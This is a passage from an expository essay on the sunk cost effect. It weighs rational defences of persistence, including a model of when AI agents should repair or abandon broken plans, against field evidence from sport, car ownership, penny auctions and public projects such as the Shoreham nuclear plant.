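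McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people can rationally let past spending affect a decision in a broad range of situations. Past spending may carry information, affect a reputation, or leave too little money or time for anything else. The last reason is the simplest. A firm that had €10 million and has spent €8 million on its own system can finish it for €2 million, but can't afford a better one at €4 million. A firm with more money would switch. Similarly, a person who has worked in a profession for 25 years may have too few working years left to benefit from retraining.

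### Past spending as information

Suppose a machine has a fault with ten possible causes, all equally likely. Each test checks one cause and costs €10,000, and finding the cause is worth €40,000. The search would take 5.5 tests on average, costing €55,000, so the owner shouldn't begin. But an owner who began anyway and has had seven failed tests should carry on, because finding the cause among the remaining three takes two tests on average, costing €20,000. Each failed test has improved the odds by ruling out a cause, unlike the missed forecasts in the earlier case, which made the odds worse.

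This case differs because the owner knows the list is complete. If there had been an even chance that the list left out the real cause, seven failures would have raised that chance to 77%. An approver who hears that "we must be close by now" should therefore ask how the team knows it is looking in the right place.

Past spending can also be evidence of a project's value when the reasons for starting it have been forgotten. Baliga and Ely (2011) built a theory of sunk cost effects on this idea in *Mnemonomics*. Suppose a manager takes over two half-built projects whose original forecasts have been lost. The first cost €1 million to start and the second €9 million, and the predecessor expected to pay another €5 million to finish each. A sensible predecessor would have started the first only if they expected it to be worth more than €6 million, and the second only if they expected more than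 €14 million. If projects of this kind are equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to €20 million, the first is now worth €13 million on average and the second €17 million. If the cost of finishing each project then rises to €15 million, the manager should finish the second and drop the first.

Baliga and Ely's experiment gave the theory some support. Participants normally invested less after a higher sunk cost, but they invested more in a version that limited their memory. But the inference is only as reliable as the first decision, and anyone who still has the original forecast is better off using that.

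Real projects rarely give such clear information. The management researcher Michael Bowen argued in 1987 that many supposed cases of escalation are dilemmas, because the feedback was too ambiguous to show that continuing was a mistake. The later simulation by Bowen and Radzicki can end in success, withdrawal or escalation past the point of economic sense, and a manager halfway through a real project may not know which of these the project is heading for. If the engineers' honest estimates of success fall on both sides of the stopping threshold, continuing and stopping are both defensible.

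Ambiguity is a limited excuse for continuing because it supports stopping just as much. It is a poor excuse for a manager who could have resolved it with little time or money.

### Earning trust by persisting

People who stick with a failing project may benefit in ways the project's accounts don't show. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested this in three preregistered experiments that recruited 3,888 Americans. They analysed the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks, and report that including the others would not have changed the pattern of results.

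In the first experiment, people read about a chief executive whose product was 90% complete when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive finished the product, and others that the executive dropped it. Those who read that the executive finished it gave higher ratings for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference in rated ability was smaller and could be due to chance. They also found the executive funnier, so some of the effect may come from a better overall impression.

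The second experiment used a trust game. Each observer received a small bonus and could send any part of it to another player. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the other player decided how much to return. Observers sent 60% of their money to a player who had chosen to finish the product and 47% to one who had chosen to drop it. The other player was fictitious, so the choice was the only thing that differed between the two cases.

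In the third experiment, real participants chose whether to finish the product and then said how much they would return in the game. Those who chose to finish it returned 35% of the tripled money, compared with 31% among those who dropped it. The people who persisted were slightly more trustworthy, but because participants picked their own option, persisting may not have caused the difference.

Together, the averages suggest how persistence can pay. For every dollar an observer has, a persister receives $1.80 after tripling and keeps about $1.17, while a player who dropped the product receives $1.41 and keeps about $0.97. The persister ends up with about 20% more, despite giving more back. Sending more to persisters is also reasonable for observers, since a dollar sent to a persister returns about $1.05 and a dollar sent to a quitter about $0.93.

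Dorison and colleagues caution that the sums were small and that the players met only once. The scenario also resembles the one about the radar-blank plane and has the same weakness. Observers may have trusted someone who completed a nearly finished job, which is different from trusting someone who keeps paying for a job with no end in sight.

Participants were no more likely to finish the product when they knew the observer would see their choice, so they did not seem to be trying to impress the observer. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people have internalized how others would judge them and act on it even when alone.

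A good reputation is a real future benefit, but the people who pay for it may not be the ones who benefit. Suppose the eight-step plan is a health authority's new patient-records system, with the amounts in millions of euros. After five steps the chance of success has fallen to 15%. Continuing has an expected value of 15 − 30 = −15, and stopping costs 5, so continuing costs taxpayers €10 million more on average. If stopping would drive away suppliers and cost the authority a further €11 million, it should continue. Protecting the director's personal standing, however valuable to the director, doesn't justify the extra cost to taxpayers, though it can explain a decision to continue.

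### Philosophical defences

Philosophers who defend honouring sunk costs mostly have private decisions in mind, such as whether to use a ticket. The records system is a harder case, because taxpayers bear the losses from the director's decision.

Robert Nozick argued in 1993 that a tendency to honour sunk costs can be useful. If you know you'll feel obliged to use what you have paid for, you can buy a year's gym membership now to get yourself to exercise later, when you feel lazier. Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* describes Steele's 1996 objection that this is a reason to want the tendency, but does not make each act that follows from it reasonable.

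Doody also distinguishes binding from betting. You can buy an opera ticket to bind yourself to going, even if you don't feel like it on the night, or as a bet that you will want to go. Doody considers the Concorde a bet, since Britain and France presumably wanted it only if it would be profitable. The records system was also a bet, because people wanted it only if it worked, so Nozick's defence doesn't apply. Binding protects a plan against moods, but here the evidence has changed. A gym member who binds a future self bears the consequences of any mistake, whereas a director who signs long contracts to make cancellation painful binds successors and taxpayers.

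Being known to honour sunk costs can also help in a contest by convincing a rival that you won't back down. In *Sunk Costs*, Brian Weatherson (2004) compares this with throwing your steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken. The tactic can work well, but it's a terrible one if circumstances change.

Thomas Kelly argued in 2004 that what we do now can affect what past efforts amounted to, so one might reasonably continue in order to keep other people's sacrifices from having been in vain. Weatherson found the idea interesting but wanted to know which past actions deserve redeeming. For example, the Boston Red Sox kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary, but nobody thinks signing him was a sacrifice that later decisions should redeem.

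Kauppinen gives a partial answer in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, counting a past investment as sunk only if nothing you can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. In one of Kauppinen's examples, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction must choose between two equally worthwhile jobs, one helping immigrants and the other helping young people, many of whom struggle with addiction. It seems reasonable to prefer the second, because it would give the lawyer's years of addiction a purpose. By contrast, going to the worse of two concerts to avoid wasting a ticket doesn't make the money any better spent.

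The lawyer's jobs are equally good in every other respect, so redemption only has to break a tie. For the director, past work on the records system is redeemed only if the system succeeds, so the value of redeeming it has to be multiplied by 15%. That value would have to be about €67 million, two-thirds as much as the system itself, to make continuing the better option. If the system had no chance of success, redemption would add nothing to the case for continuing. Kelly's argument can therefore lower a stopping threshold somewhat, but unlike a strong enough sunk cost bias, it can't push one below zero.

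When a plan harms other people, the harm already done may even be a reason to stop. *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence* (Uzan, 2020) describes four views on this among writers on just war, called Quota, Prospect, Addition and Discount. Suppose a just war's aims could justify at most 10,000 civilian deaths. That many have died, and winning would kill another 1,000. On the Quota view, the war must end because it has already caused all the deaths its aims could justify. On the Prospect view, only future deaths count, so the war may continue because 1,000 is well below 10,000. But if those 1,000 die without bringing victory, the same reasoning permits another 1,000, and then another. This is the same problem as with the repeated forecasts, but with lives instead of money. The Quota view avoids it, but can require giving up when victory may be very close.

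Doody's own defence is that continuing can let people tell a better story about themselves. People suffer what Doody calls diachronic misfortune when their choices lead to an outcome they like less than one they could have reached by choosing differently earlier. Someone who buys a $100 opera ticket and stays at home has plainly suffered it. By going, they can pass for someone who wanted to go all along. Nobody feels the same pressure to wear a rented raincoat on a sunny day, because wearing it would only draw attention to the mistake. Doody argues that we care about such stories because we depend on one another. People want teammates who are predictable and usually succeed, so over time we have come to value looking like that for its own sake.

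The trust experiments partly support this. They suggest that observers reward consistency, but observers rated the persisters' ability hardly any higher, so persisting may do little to make someone look successful. Doody also finds it significant that no animal has unambiguously shown the sunk cost effect, since animals don't tell stories about themselves. The finding that capuchins and rhesus monkeys persisted far too long now weakens that point.

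Even if Doody is right about private life, the defence is weak when other people pay. A director who hides a lost bet deprives taxpayers of the information they need to stop losing money, while an opera-goer who does the same loses only an evening. Doody allows that other considerations can outweigh the desire for a flattering story, and €10 million of public money is plausibly one of them.

### Plans that other people rely on

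A better reason to keep an imperfect public plan is that others have arranged their work around it. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models this mathematically for AI agents whose plans break partway through, for example because a flight is cancelled. The same logic applies to any plan with many dependent steps.

When something breaks, the agent can repair the plan, replace it with a new one or abandon the goal. Tewari gives these options the following values, where σ is the cost to other people of each step that changes:

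Repair: value of the best new plan − loss of quality − cost of repairing − σ × steps changed
Replace: value of the best new plan − cost of replanning − σ × steps changed
Abandon: value of the best alternative

The depth of the damage is the share of remaining steps that are broken or depend on a broken one. As depth increases, more quality is lost and repair costs more, but the cost of replacement stays the same. There is therefore usually a depth beyond which replacement is better than repair.

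The next table applies Tewari's illustrative figures to a plan with 30 steps left, half of them affected. Abandoning is worth 20.

| | Repair | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the resulting plan | 37.2 | 40.0 |
| Cost of making the change | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Steps changed | about 4 | 24 |
| Net value if nobody relies on the plan | 34.6 | 37.0 |
| Net value if each changed step costs others 0.25 | 33.6 | 31.0 |

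If nobody relies on the plan, the agent should replace it. Once each changed step causes others a loss of more than about 0.12, the agent should repair the old plan, even though the new one is better.

A second version of the model lets problems build up over time. If every revision has a fixed cost, the best policy is to tolerate small mismatches and act only when they pass a threshold. Until then, the agent rightly carries out a plan it would never choose if it were starting afresh. Tewari assumes that each repair makes the plan more awkward to run, a burden called "patch debt". If patch debt can grow large enough, the agent eventually does better to rebuild.

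A plan is also easier to repair when its steps form several separate chains instead of one long one. If a random step breaks in a single chain of 30, an average of 15.5 steps need rechecking, including the broken one. With three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5. An approver can see this difference before the work starts.

This argument doesn't rely on sunk costs, because every term in the model concerns the future. If replanning takes no time or effort and nobody depends on the old plan, the model gives no reason to keep it. Tewari expects the argument to matter more as AI systems make new plans almost effortless to produce, because an agent that ignores the people relying on it would then change course at nearly every disturbance.

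This model is theoretical. Tewari ran about 1.6 million numerical checks and found no violations, but the checks test only whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions, not whether the assumptions fit real agents or organisations. The outside evidence is only qualitative. In a benchmark of travel-planning agents, repairing an itinerary kept 86–92% of it, while replanning kept 57–65%, and no single strategy was best everywhere.

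Somebody also has to choose σ, and a person attached to a plan can choose a high one. With the figures above, any σ over about 0.67 per step makes repair better than replacement, however deep the damage. The model includes no such penalty for abandoning a plan unless the user subtracts it from the value of the alternative, but people who rely on a plan also suffer when it disappears. An approver should get the estimate from the people who would be harmed, such as clinics that already use parts of the records system and would have to retrain their staff if it closed.

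### Stopping too early

Warnings about sunk costs can encourage the opposite mistake, abandoning a project that is worth finishing. Say you buy a house for €300,000 to renovate and sell, and the market then falls. You could sell it as it is for €220,000, or spend €50,000 on the renovation and sell it for €290,000. You would lose €60,000 by renovating, compared with €80,000 by selling now, so renovating is the better choice. But the project's total cost would exceed the sale price, which puts people off.

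Doody describes this "reverse sunk cost effect", which Chip Heath demonstrated in experiments published in 1995. People showing the effect would finish the renovation if the house had been a gift, but abandon it because they paid for it. Past spending still drives their decision, but toward stopping. Baliga and Ely's participants tended to show this effect when their memory was unrestricted, and so did those in Negrini and colleagues' study.

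A cap on total spending would have kept the approver who believed one missed forecast after another from escalating, but it would also stop the renovation prematurely. The cap is useful when forecasts of the remaining cost are unreliable, but if they are sound, it can end a project worth finishing.

Stopping too early is also harder to detect than continuing too long. The costs of a project that continued, such as the Concorde, are visible, but no one can observe what an abandoned project would have earned. Collections of famous failures are therefore weak evidence of which mistake is more common.

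### Telling justified persistence from escalation

The newcomer test from the start needs refining, because a newcomer who knows nothing of the past would miss the seven failed tests on the machine or the run of missed forecasts. The newcomer should know everything the history reveals and have the same remaining budget and the same obligations to people who rely on the plan, but should have had no part in the earlier spending. If this person would stop and the current manager won't, the manager needs another reason to continue. The test can also favor continuing, since a newcomer who inherited the house would renovate it.

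It also helps to imagine that the plan is certain to fail and see which reasons for continuing remain. The hope of redeeming past work disappears, but closing the system would still have a cost for clinics, which may be enough to justify finishing. If the only reason left is a feeling that stopping would waste past work, that is a sunk cost effect.

Any remaining benefit of continuing should go to the people the decision maker is acting for. One way to check this is to imagine explaining the reason for continuing to those who will pay. A decision maker could defend "Closing it would cost the clinics more than finishing it" to taxpayers, but not "I would look as if I had made a mistake."

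Finally, someone with a good reason to continue should be able to say what would change their mind. For the records system after five steps, that is a chance of success below 25%. If the chance could be anywhere from 15% to 40%, a request for one more study is reasonable because the result might change the decision. If everybody agrees that the chance is between 10% and 20%, another study only delays stopping. Tewari proves more generally that measuring the damage has no value when every plausible result leads to the same choice.

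## Evidence from firms, sport, consumers and public projects

Most of the experiments described so far used students or online volunteers, and most of the money was imaginary. Managers who spend real money, face the same decision often and quickly see the results might do better. Professional sports teams are a good test because they employ such managers and keep detailed records of each player's performance.

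### Basketball and football

Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. A team with an early pick passes up everyone else still available and usually pays the player more. Once the season starts, it cannot recover these costs, so a coach who wants to win should play whoever is best. In 1995 Barry Staw and Ha Hoang studied players from the 1980–86 drafts and found that those chosen earlier got more time on court, even after allowing for performance, injuries, trades and position. Each place earlier in the draft meant 22.8 more minutes over a player's second season and 13.8 more over the fifth, according to *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* (Leeds, Leeds and Motomura, 2013). A player chosen 10th would therefore play 228 minutes more in the second season than an equally good player chosen 20th, or nearly three minutes a game.

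Teams might have good reasons for this. Draft position reflects what scouts saw in a player, and some of that may not show up in a season or two of statistics. The worst teams also pick first, so they may have nobody better to send on. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, expected such explanations to eliminate the effect. They repeated Staw and Hoang's analysis with data on 229 players from the 1986–91 drafts and got very similar results. The effect in the early seasons remained when they added measures of how good each player's substitutes were and how highly an independent expert had ranked the player before the draft.

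In their most demanding test, they first predicted each player's performance from earlier seasons, draft position and other facts, so that the prediction included whatever the draft revealed about ability. Then they checked whether draft position still affected playing time among players with the same predicted performance. It did, but only about half as much. Each place earlier in the draft added 14 minutes of playing time over the second season and 2 over the fifth, and the effect was statistically significant only in the second and third seasons. The second-season gap between the players chosen 10th and 20th shrinks to less than two minutes a game.

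Camerer and Weber considered this the most conclusive field evidence of irrational escalation then available, but it is less conclusive about sunk costs. They point out that the team that picks a player is often the one that overrates that player most, and it may need a few seasons to find out. Such a forecasting error would produce the same pattern. They also reasoned that if teams are responding to the wasted pick, its effect should disappear when the player moves to a team that didn't use the pick. They found no significant drop in the effect after trades, although there may have been too few trades to detect one.

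Leeds and colleagues instead looked for sudden drops in playing time from one draft pick to the next, using data on 409 players drafted between 1995 and 2005. By then first-round picks received guaranteed three-year contracts, while second-round picks earned much less and often had no guarantee. The last player chosen in the first round is probably about as good as the first chosen in the second, but costs the team much more. If sunk costs matter, playing time should drop suddenly between them. It didn't, and the few significant differences went the other way. Playing time also didn't drop after the last of the "lottery picks", the early choices that go to teams that missed the play-offs.

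This result doesn't rule out the earlier ones. A test for sudden drops will miss an effect that declines smoothly from one pick to the next, which is what Staw and Hoang measured. The lottery comparison involves little difference in money, since the last lottery pick costs only about 5% more than the next player. The sample also leaves out anyone who never played 500 minutes in a season. If teams gave weak first-round picks a chance and left equally weak second-round picks on the bench, many of those second-round picks would be missing from the data.

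In American football, the same method found a large effect. Keefer (2017), in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in the National Football League*, compared players chosen just before and just after the end of the first round. The first-round players were no more productive, but they were better paid and started more games. Keefer estimated that a 10% increase in a player's share of the team's salary limit led to 2.7 more starts, when the regular season had 16 games. This estimate attributes the whole difference to pay, but first-round picks also have a reputation, and fans and coaches may expect them to start regardless of their pay.

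The NFL introduced a fixed pay scale for new players in 2011. In *Did the 2011 Change to NFL Rookie Compensation Alter How Sunk Costs Affect Utilization?* (Keefer, 2021), the sunk-cost effect was about as large as before but not evident after a player's first season. That limit applies to newly drafted players near the cut-off, but among defensive players in general, higher pay brought more playing time throughout an average career.

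A newer basketball study used salary instead of draft position, since people may forget where a player was drafted but the salary matters every season. When two players performed equally well, the better-paid one got slightly more playing time, according to the University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019). One of the researchers suspected, in line with Arkes and Blumer's explanation, that teams didn't want to look wasteful by leaving their most expensive players on the bench. But salary, like draft position, also reflects a judgement of how good a player is, so the study has the same problem as the draft research.

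Ordinary firms are harder to study than sports teams because nobody publishes daily statistics on them. Camerer and Weber discuss three attempts. In one, banks with more turnover among their managers were more willing to write off bad loans. In another, supervisors' ratings of employees depended on whether the supervisor had hired them. In the third, entrepreneurs who had founded their businesses invested more in them than those who had bought theirs. Escalation could explain all three results, but so could honest differences of opinion. For example, people tend to found a business because they think unusually well of it, and they may go on thinking so. Preference causes the same difficulty in Staw's original experiment, and in these three studies nobody could assign the first decision at random.

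### Cars in Singapore

Car buyers in Singapore also commit large sums of their own money. The country limits the number of cars on its roads, so a buyer must buy a ten-year certificate at a government auction and pay a registration fee. An owner who gives up the car early gets back at most 80% of the price of the certificate and 75% of the fee. If the certificate costs S$50,000 and the fee is S$20,000, the buyer loses at least S$15,000 as soon as the car is registered, however much they drive it.

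Certificate prices change from one auction to the next, so people who bought the same model at different times lost different amounts. Ho, Png and Reza (2017) used this variation in *Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars* to study 8,264 cars of one brand. The dealer had recorded each car's odometer reading at every service. The cars sold for S$177,000 on average, and the average sunk cost was about S$17,000.

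Car owners whose sunk cost was 10% higher drove about 0.5% more. Government policy raised the sunk cost by about S$13,000 between 2009 and 2013, and these estimates imply that the increase added 86 kilometres a month, or 5.6%, to driving in the first four years of ownership. The effect is small, but it works against a policy meant to reduce congestion.

Higher car prices could also raise average driving by deterring people who plan to drive little. Ho and colleagues addressed this possibility in several ways. They analysed changes in each car's use over time, which removed any constant difference between keen and reluctant drivers. They also found that driving declined faster with the car's age when the sunk cost was higher. This fits the idea that people gradually write off what they have paid, whereas keen drivers have no particular reason to lose interest sooner. The researchers tested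 and rejected the explanation that people buy at a high price because of a temporary need, such as a distant job, and then drive less when it ends. They also found that sunk costs increased driving in Hong Kong, where cars are expensive but the government does not impose such explicit losses. This is fairly good evidence, although prices were not assigned at random.

### Penny auctions

A penny auction is a commercial auction similar to the dollar auction. Each bid carries a nonrefundable fee, adds a little time to a countdown and usually raises the price slightly. When the countdown reaches zero, the last bidder buys the item at the current price. In *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, Augenblick analysed 166,000 of these auctions on the website Swoopo, where each bid cost 75 cents.

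Suppose a Swoopo auction offers a prize worth $150, each bid costs 75 cents, and the price stays at zero. A bid is worth making if there is at least a 0.5% chance that nobody will bid again, because 0.5% of $150 is 75 cents. If the price has risen to $50, the prize is worth only $100 to the winner, so the chance must be at least 0.75%. The bids a player has already made don't affect either calculation. If players were rational, Swoopo should on average have taken in no more than the prize was worth. It took in 51% more, for a total profit of about $26 million. In auctions for cash, where players couldn't have mistaken the prize's value, average revenue was about twice its face value.

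Players may overpay simply because they enjoy winning or gambling. Augenblick distinguished these motives from sunk costs by looking at when people overpaid. Players who like to gamble should overpay from the first bid, while players affected by sunk costs should start out about right and overpay more as their spending mounts. Most auctions fit the sunk-cost pattern. Early bids were worth roughly what they cost, but late in a long auction players paid 75 cents for a chance worth 18 to 24 cents. In the 7% of auctions where each bid raised the price by one cent, however, players overpaid from the start, which sunk costs can't explain.

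Long auctions may also just attract stubborn people, so Augenblick used a smaller set of 13 million bids to follow individual players across auctions and compare each player with themselves. When a player's spending in an auction doubled, their chance of leaving after a bid fell by about 1.9 percentage points. Whether or not an auction allowed automatic bidding, players responded to a proportional increase in their past spending at least half as strongly as to the same proportional increase in the prize's value. Money they had recently spent in other auctions made almost no difference, which suggests that they kept a separate mental account for each auction.

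Augenblick concedes that this still isn't an experiment. The same person may want a camera badly on Monday and only mildly on Thursday, and would then spend more and hold out longer on Monday. In this comparison, that difference would look like an effect of sunk costs.

Experience made players less susceptible to the effect of past spending, but it was expensive. Beginners lost about 60 cents on each 75-cent bid. The effect came close to zero only among players who had made 30,000 to 60,000 bids, which would have cost at least $22,500 at full price. Augenblick estimates that a player who had made 1,000 bids was still about 40% as susceptible as a beginner. Few approvers will ever make a thousand decisions of the same kind, let alone see the result of each within minutes.

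### Where the effect did not appear

Sunk costs matter to charities that distribute health products in poor countries. Some argue that people don't value or use what they get for free, and that charging a little would make them use it more. In *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2007) tested this in Lusaka, Zambia, with Clorin, a bleach solution that makes water safe to drink.

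The researchers separated the effect of paying from the effect of wanting the product. Sellers went to about 1,000 households and offered each a bottle at a randomly chosen price. Households that agreed to buy then received a surprise discount, also chosen at random. Two families might both agree to pay 600 kwacha, but one gets a discount and pays only 200. They wanted the bottle about equally, so if the family that paid 600 uses more of it, the higher price is the likely reason. About two weeks later, the researchers tested the households' drinking water for chlorine.

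Households that had paid more were no more likely to have treated their water, and some estimates suggested they were less likely to. The same was true of people who showed a sunk cost effect when answering hypothetical questions. Use did rise with the price a household had been willing to pay. Among buyers, a 10% higher offer price was associated with 4% more use, according to a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL. Without the surprise discounts, the researchers would have seen that people who paid more used more, and could easily have mistaken this for a sunk cost effect.

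Ashraf and colleagues could rule out a sunk-cost effect about as large as the effect of wanting the product, but not a much smaller one. The difference they found between paying something and paying nothing was in the direction the charities expected, though it could have been chance. Clorin was also cheap, at around 25 US cents a bottle, and families who didn't put it in their water probably used it for cleaning. If people honour sunk costs to avoid waste, a product with a second use is a poor test of the effect. But Ho and colleagues cite a similar experiment in Kenya that found no clear relation between what people paid for mosquito nets and whether they used them.

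Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy*, tested for the effect in the laboratory with the treasure-hunting game mentioned earlier. Players did not know in advance whether a voyage's cost would be high or low. Islands that cost more to reach were no more worth digging on, so staying longer on them would be an almost pure case of the effect. The researchers varied eleven features of the game to try to provoke it, including the visual display and whether players could see on arrival how much treasure an island held. They found only a small, erratic effect, and the features meant to strengthen it mostly made no difference.

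In Negrini and colleagues' investment experiment, the usual sunk-cost bias appeared in hypothetical scenarios but reversed in actual investments. Like the findings from households in Zambia, this is a reason for caution about questionnaires, because people who say they would honour a sunk cost in an imagined case may not do so with their own money.

### Why the results differ

The size of the stakes doesn't explain why the effect is clearer in some settings than in others, and the way the past cost came to vary is a better guide. Some of the clearest effects come from football contracts and expensive cars, and some of the weakest from cheap bleach and a computer game.

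| Study | What made the past cost vary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arkes and Blumer, theatre tickets | The experimenters | Weak effect, first half of the season only |
| Ashraf and colleagues, water treatment | The experimenters | No consistent effect |
| Friedman and colleagues, treasure game | The experimenters | Small and erratic effect |
| Leeds and colleagues, basketball | Two cut-offs in the draft | No effect |
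| Keefer, football | One cut-off in the draft | Large effect |
| Camerer and Weber, basketball | Position in the draft | Effect in the second and third seasons |
| Ho and colleagues, cars | Auction prices and fees | Small effect that fades |
| Augenblick, penny auctions | The bidders' own choices | Clear effect that shrinks with experience |

The effect was weak or absent when experimenters decided what each person paid, but usually present when people's own choices or the market did. Selection therefore probably explains part of the effect in the second group of studies, because people spend more on things they want more and then stick with them. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the car and auction studies compared people with themselves and still found an effect.

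The experiments also differed in that participants mostly made one small payment and then decided how much to use something. In a penny auction people keep paying, and the next payment might still win the prize and make the earlier ones seem worthwhile. This could explain why the effect grows during an auction but fades after a single purchase, as it did with the theatre tickets and the cars. It would also fit Roth and colleagues' finding that delay weakens the effect for things already bought but strengthens it for further investments. Basketball fits this explanation less well, since a coach can't win back a draft pick by giving the player more minutes.

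If this is right, a plan that needs a new payment at each stage is closer to a penny auction than to a theatre subscription, because the approver keeps spending more and keeps getting another chance to recoup it. But this is still a guess, since none of these studies varied the number of payments while holding everything else constant.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Sports teams and car owners make thousands of similar decisions, but a government or a utility may build only one nuclear plant in a generation. Researchers who want to understand why the project continued have to rely on its history, as Jerry Ross and Barry Staw did for the Long Island Lighting Company's Shoreham plant in a 1993 article, *Organizational Escalation and Exit*.

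When the company announced the plant in the 1960s, its reasons were economic. Demand for electricity was growing quickly and nuclear power looked cheap. By the late 1970s, costs had risen far beyond the first estimate and demand was growing more slowly. Ross and Staw argue that other reasons for continuing then became more important. Executives had defended the plant in public for years, so abandoning it would have meant admitting a very large mistake. Later the plant became tied to the company's survival and to a political fight in which the nuclear industry and the federal government wanted it to open.

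Opponents eventually stopped the nuclear plant over its evacuation plan. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, federal regulators required evacuation plans for the areas around nuclear plants. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that that part of Long Island could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company finished the plant but could not run it commercially. In 1989 it agreed to hand the plant over to the state for one dollar. In return, the state backed a series of electricity price increases that kept the company solvent.

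The terms of that deal suggest that the billions already spent were not entirely sunk for the company. A utility can recover the cost of a plant through its customers' bills, but it may lose that right if it abandons the plant. Until 1989, stopping could have meant bankruptcy, a future cost that belongs in the forward-looking rule. The state's offer removed much of that cost. To give up the plant, the company needed an exit it could survive, which customers paid for, but its executives didn't have to stop caring about the past.

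Ross and Staw may still be right about the psychology, which may well have kept the company from looking for such a deal sooner, but their evidence can't settle how much it mattered. They had already developed the idea of shifting reasons in their work on EXPO 86, and in this single case they decided which events belonged to the stages they had proposed. Executives protecting their pride would also have made many of the same decisions as executives protecting the company from bankruptcy.

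### Politicians and a half-built canal

The Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway is a canal system that gives barges on the Tennessee River a shorter route to the Gulf of Mexico. Senator Jeremiah Denton of Alabama defended it in November 1981 by saying that stopping a project "in which $1.1 billion has been invested" would be an unconscionable misuse of taxpayers' money. Senator Sasser of Tennessee made a similar argument, quoted earlier.

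The waterway eventually cost about $2 billion, so much of the spending was still avoidable when Denton spoke. This made Sasser's appeal to the project's "late stage" weaker than it sounded.

The two senators may have understood all this. The waterway ran through Alabama and began in the Tennessee River system, so their states stood to gain jobs, construction contracts and cheaper transport, while taxpayers across the country paid. Continuing was therefore a sensible choice for each senator, however much had already been spent. Supporters from the region would have had the same motive in the first year of construction, when little had been spent.

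Even Arkes and Blumer's cautious inference that the senators found this argument the most compelling may go too far. Politicians choose arguments for their effect on an audience, so the speeches suggest that the senators expected other people to care about money already spent. An argument about jobs in the speaker's own state would have been less persuasive to a senator from Oregon. If the senators chose the argument for this reason, they were using a bias in their audience.

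The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* makes a broader version of this argument. The politicians and officials who keep a project alive do not necessarily lose when their government does, and the essay suggests that at every point in Concorde's history some coalition of them had an interest in continuing. The British government privately regarded the aircraft as a commercial disaster, but legal and political obstacles kept Britain and France from pulling out. On this view, teaching ministers about sunk costs would have changed little, because they already knew the project was losing money.

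### Building first so that nobody will stop

The nuclear executive quoted by Arkes and Blumer planned to use sunk costs by getting plants under construction before opponents noticed. The executive reasoned that since nobody sensible would abandon a $2.5 billion construction project, no administration would abandon a $200 billion national investment in nuclear power.

Arkes and Blumer call this way of thinking irrational, but the strategy can work even against an approver who follows the forward-looking rule perfectly. Suppose a plant costs $2.5 billion to build and will be worth $1.5 billion when finished. Nobody should start it, because it would lose $1 billion. But once the builders have spent $1.2 billion, finishing costs only another $1.3 billion, for a net gain of $0.2 billion. Leaving closing costs aside, the approver should let them finish as soon as they have spent more than $1 billion.

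Bias makes the builder's task easier. If the approver gives past spending a weight of 0.3, as in the eight-step plan, they would give in after about $770 million, so the builder has to spend $230 million less before anyone looks closely than with an unbiased approver. Learning to ignore sunk costs solves only part of the problem, because the approver loses with or without the bias by letting the money go out before the first serious review.

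Shoreham shows that the executive's strategy can fail. The builders had put as much steel and concrete in the ground as the strategy called for, but a county and a governor still kept the plant from operating. The county and governor did not have to justify the original decision, and they answered to voters who cared more about safety than about the company's money. The strategy depends on a project being controlled by people who would have to write off the investment if they stopped it, or who at least see the investment the same way.

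Penny auction sites profit from a milder version. Swoopo charged for each bid separately and let the spending accumulate, without needing to deceive anyone about its rules. The company went bankrupt in 2011, but Augenblick found that traffic to penny auction sites as a whole generally kept growing, probably because new players kept arriving. In the Zambian experiment, by contrast, charging people to get them to use something had no clear effect, so anyone who plans to exploit sunk costs, for good or bad purposes, can't count on them to work.

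### What the famous cases leave out

Writers choose cases like Shoreham because they went badly, and this can make a sound policy of persistence look foolish. Suppose 100 projects run into trouble halfway through. Each needs another €10 million and has a 40% chance of producing something worth €30 million, and stopping costs nothing. Continuing is worth €2 million per project on average, so the managers are right to continue all of them. If forty succeed and sixty fail, someone who collects only the failures will have sixty true accounts of managers who spent another €10 million after clear warnings.

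Readers of such a book also know how each story ends. Camerer and Weber point out that hindsight makes people overestimate how easy a disaster was to avoid. People remember the warnings that proved right but forget the false alarms and the projects they concerned.

Even a complete history of a project rarely includes what would have happened if work had stopped. The Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway carried far less traffic than its planners had forecast, which is a good reason to think nobody should have started it. To judge the 1981 decision to continue, we would also need to know how much it would have cost to close the half-finished works, how much traffic it was reasonable to expect at the time, and what else Congress would have done with the money.

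## Whether people who approve long plans are more exposed

Members of Congress funded the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, but other people built it. Approvers like them may find it either harder or easier to stop a failing plan than the people doing the work.

People who approve long plans usually made the first decision, so the responsibility effect, to the extent that it is real, applies to them. They hear about problems late, often from people who want the work to continue. At many review points, the plan also continues unless they object.

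Late news does harm even if the approver has no bias. Suppose the eight-step plan from earlier, worth 100 if it succeeds, runs into trouble after the second step and its chance of success drops to 30%. The stopping threshold is then 55%, so an approver who hears at once should stop, having lost 25 including the closing costs. If the news arrives only after the fifth step, the threshold has fallen to 25% and the approver should let the plan finish, but the expected loss has doubled to 50.

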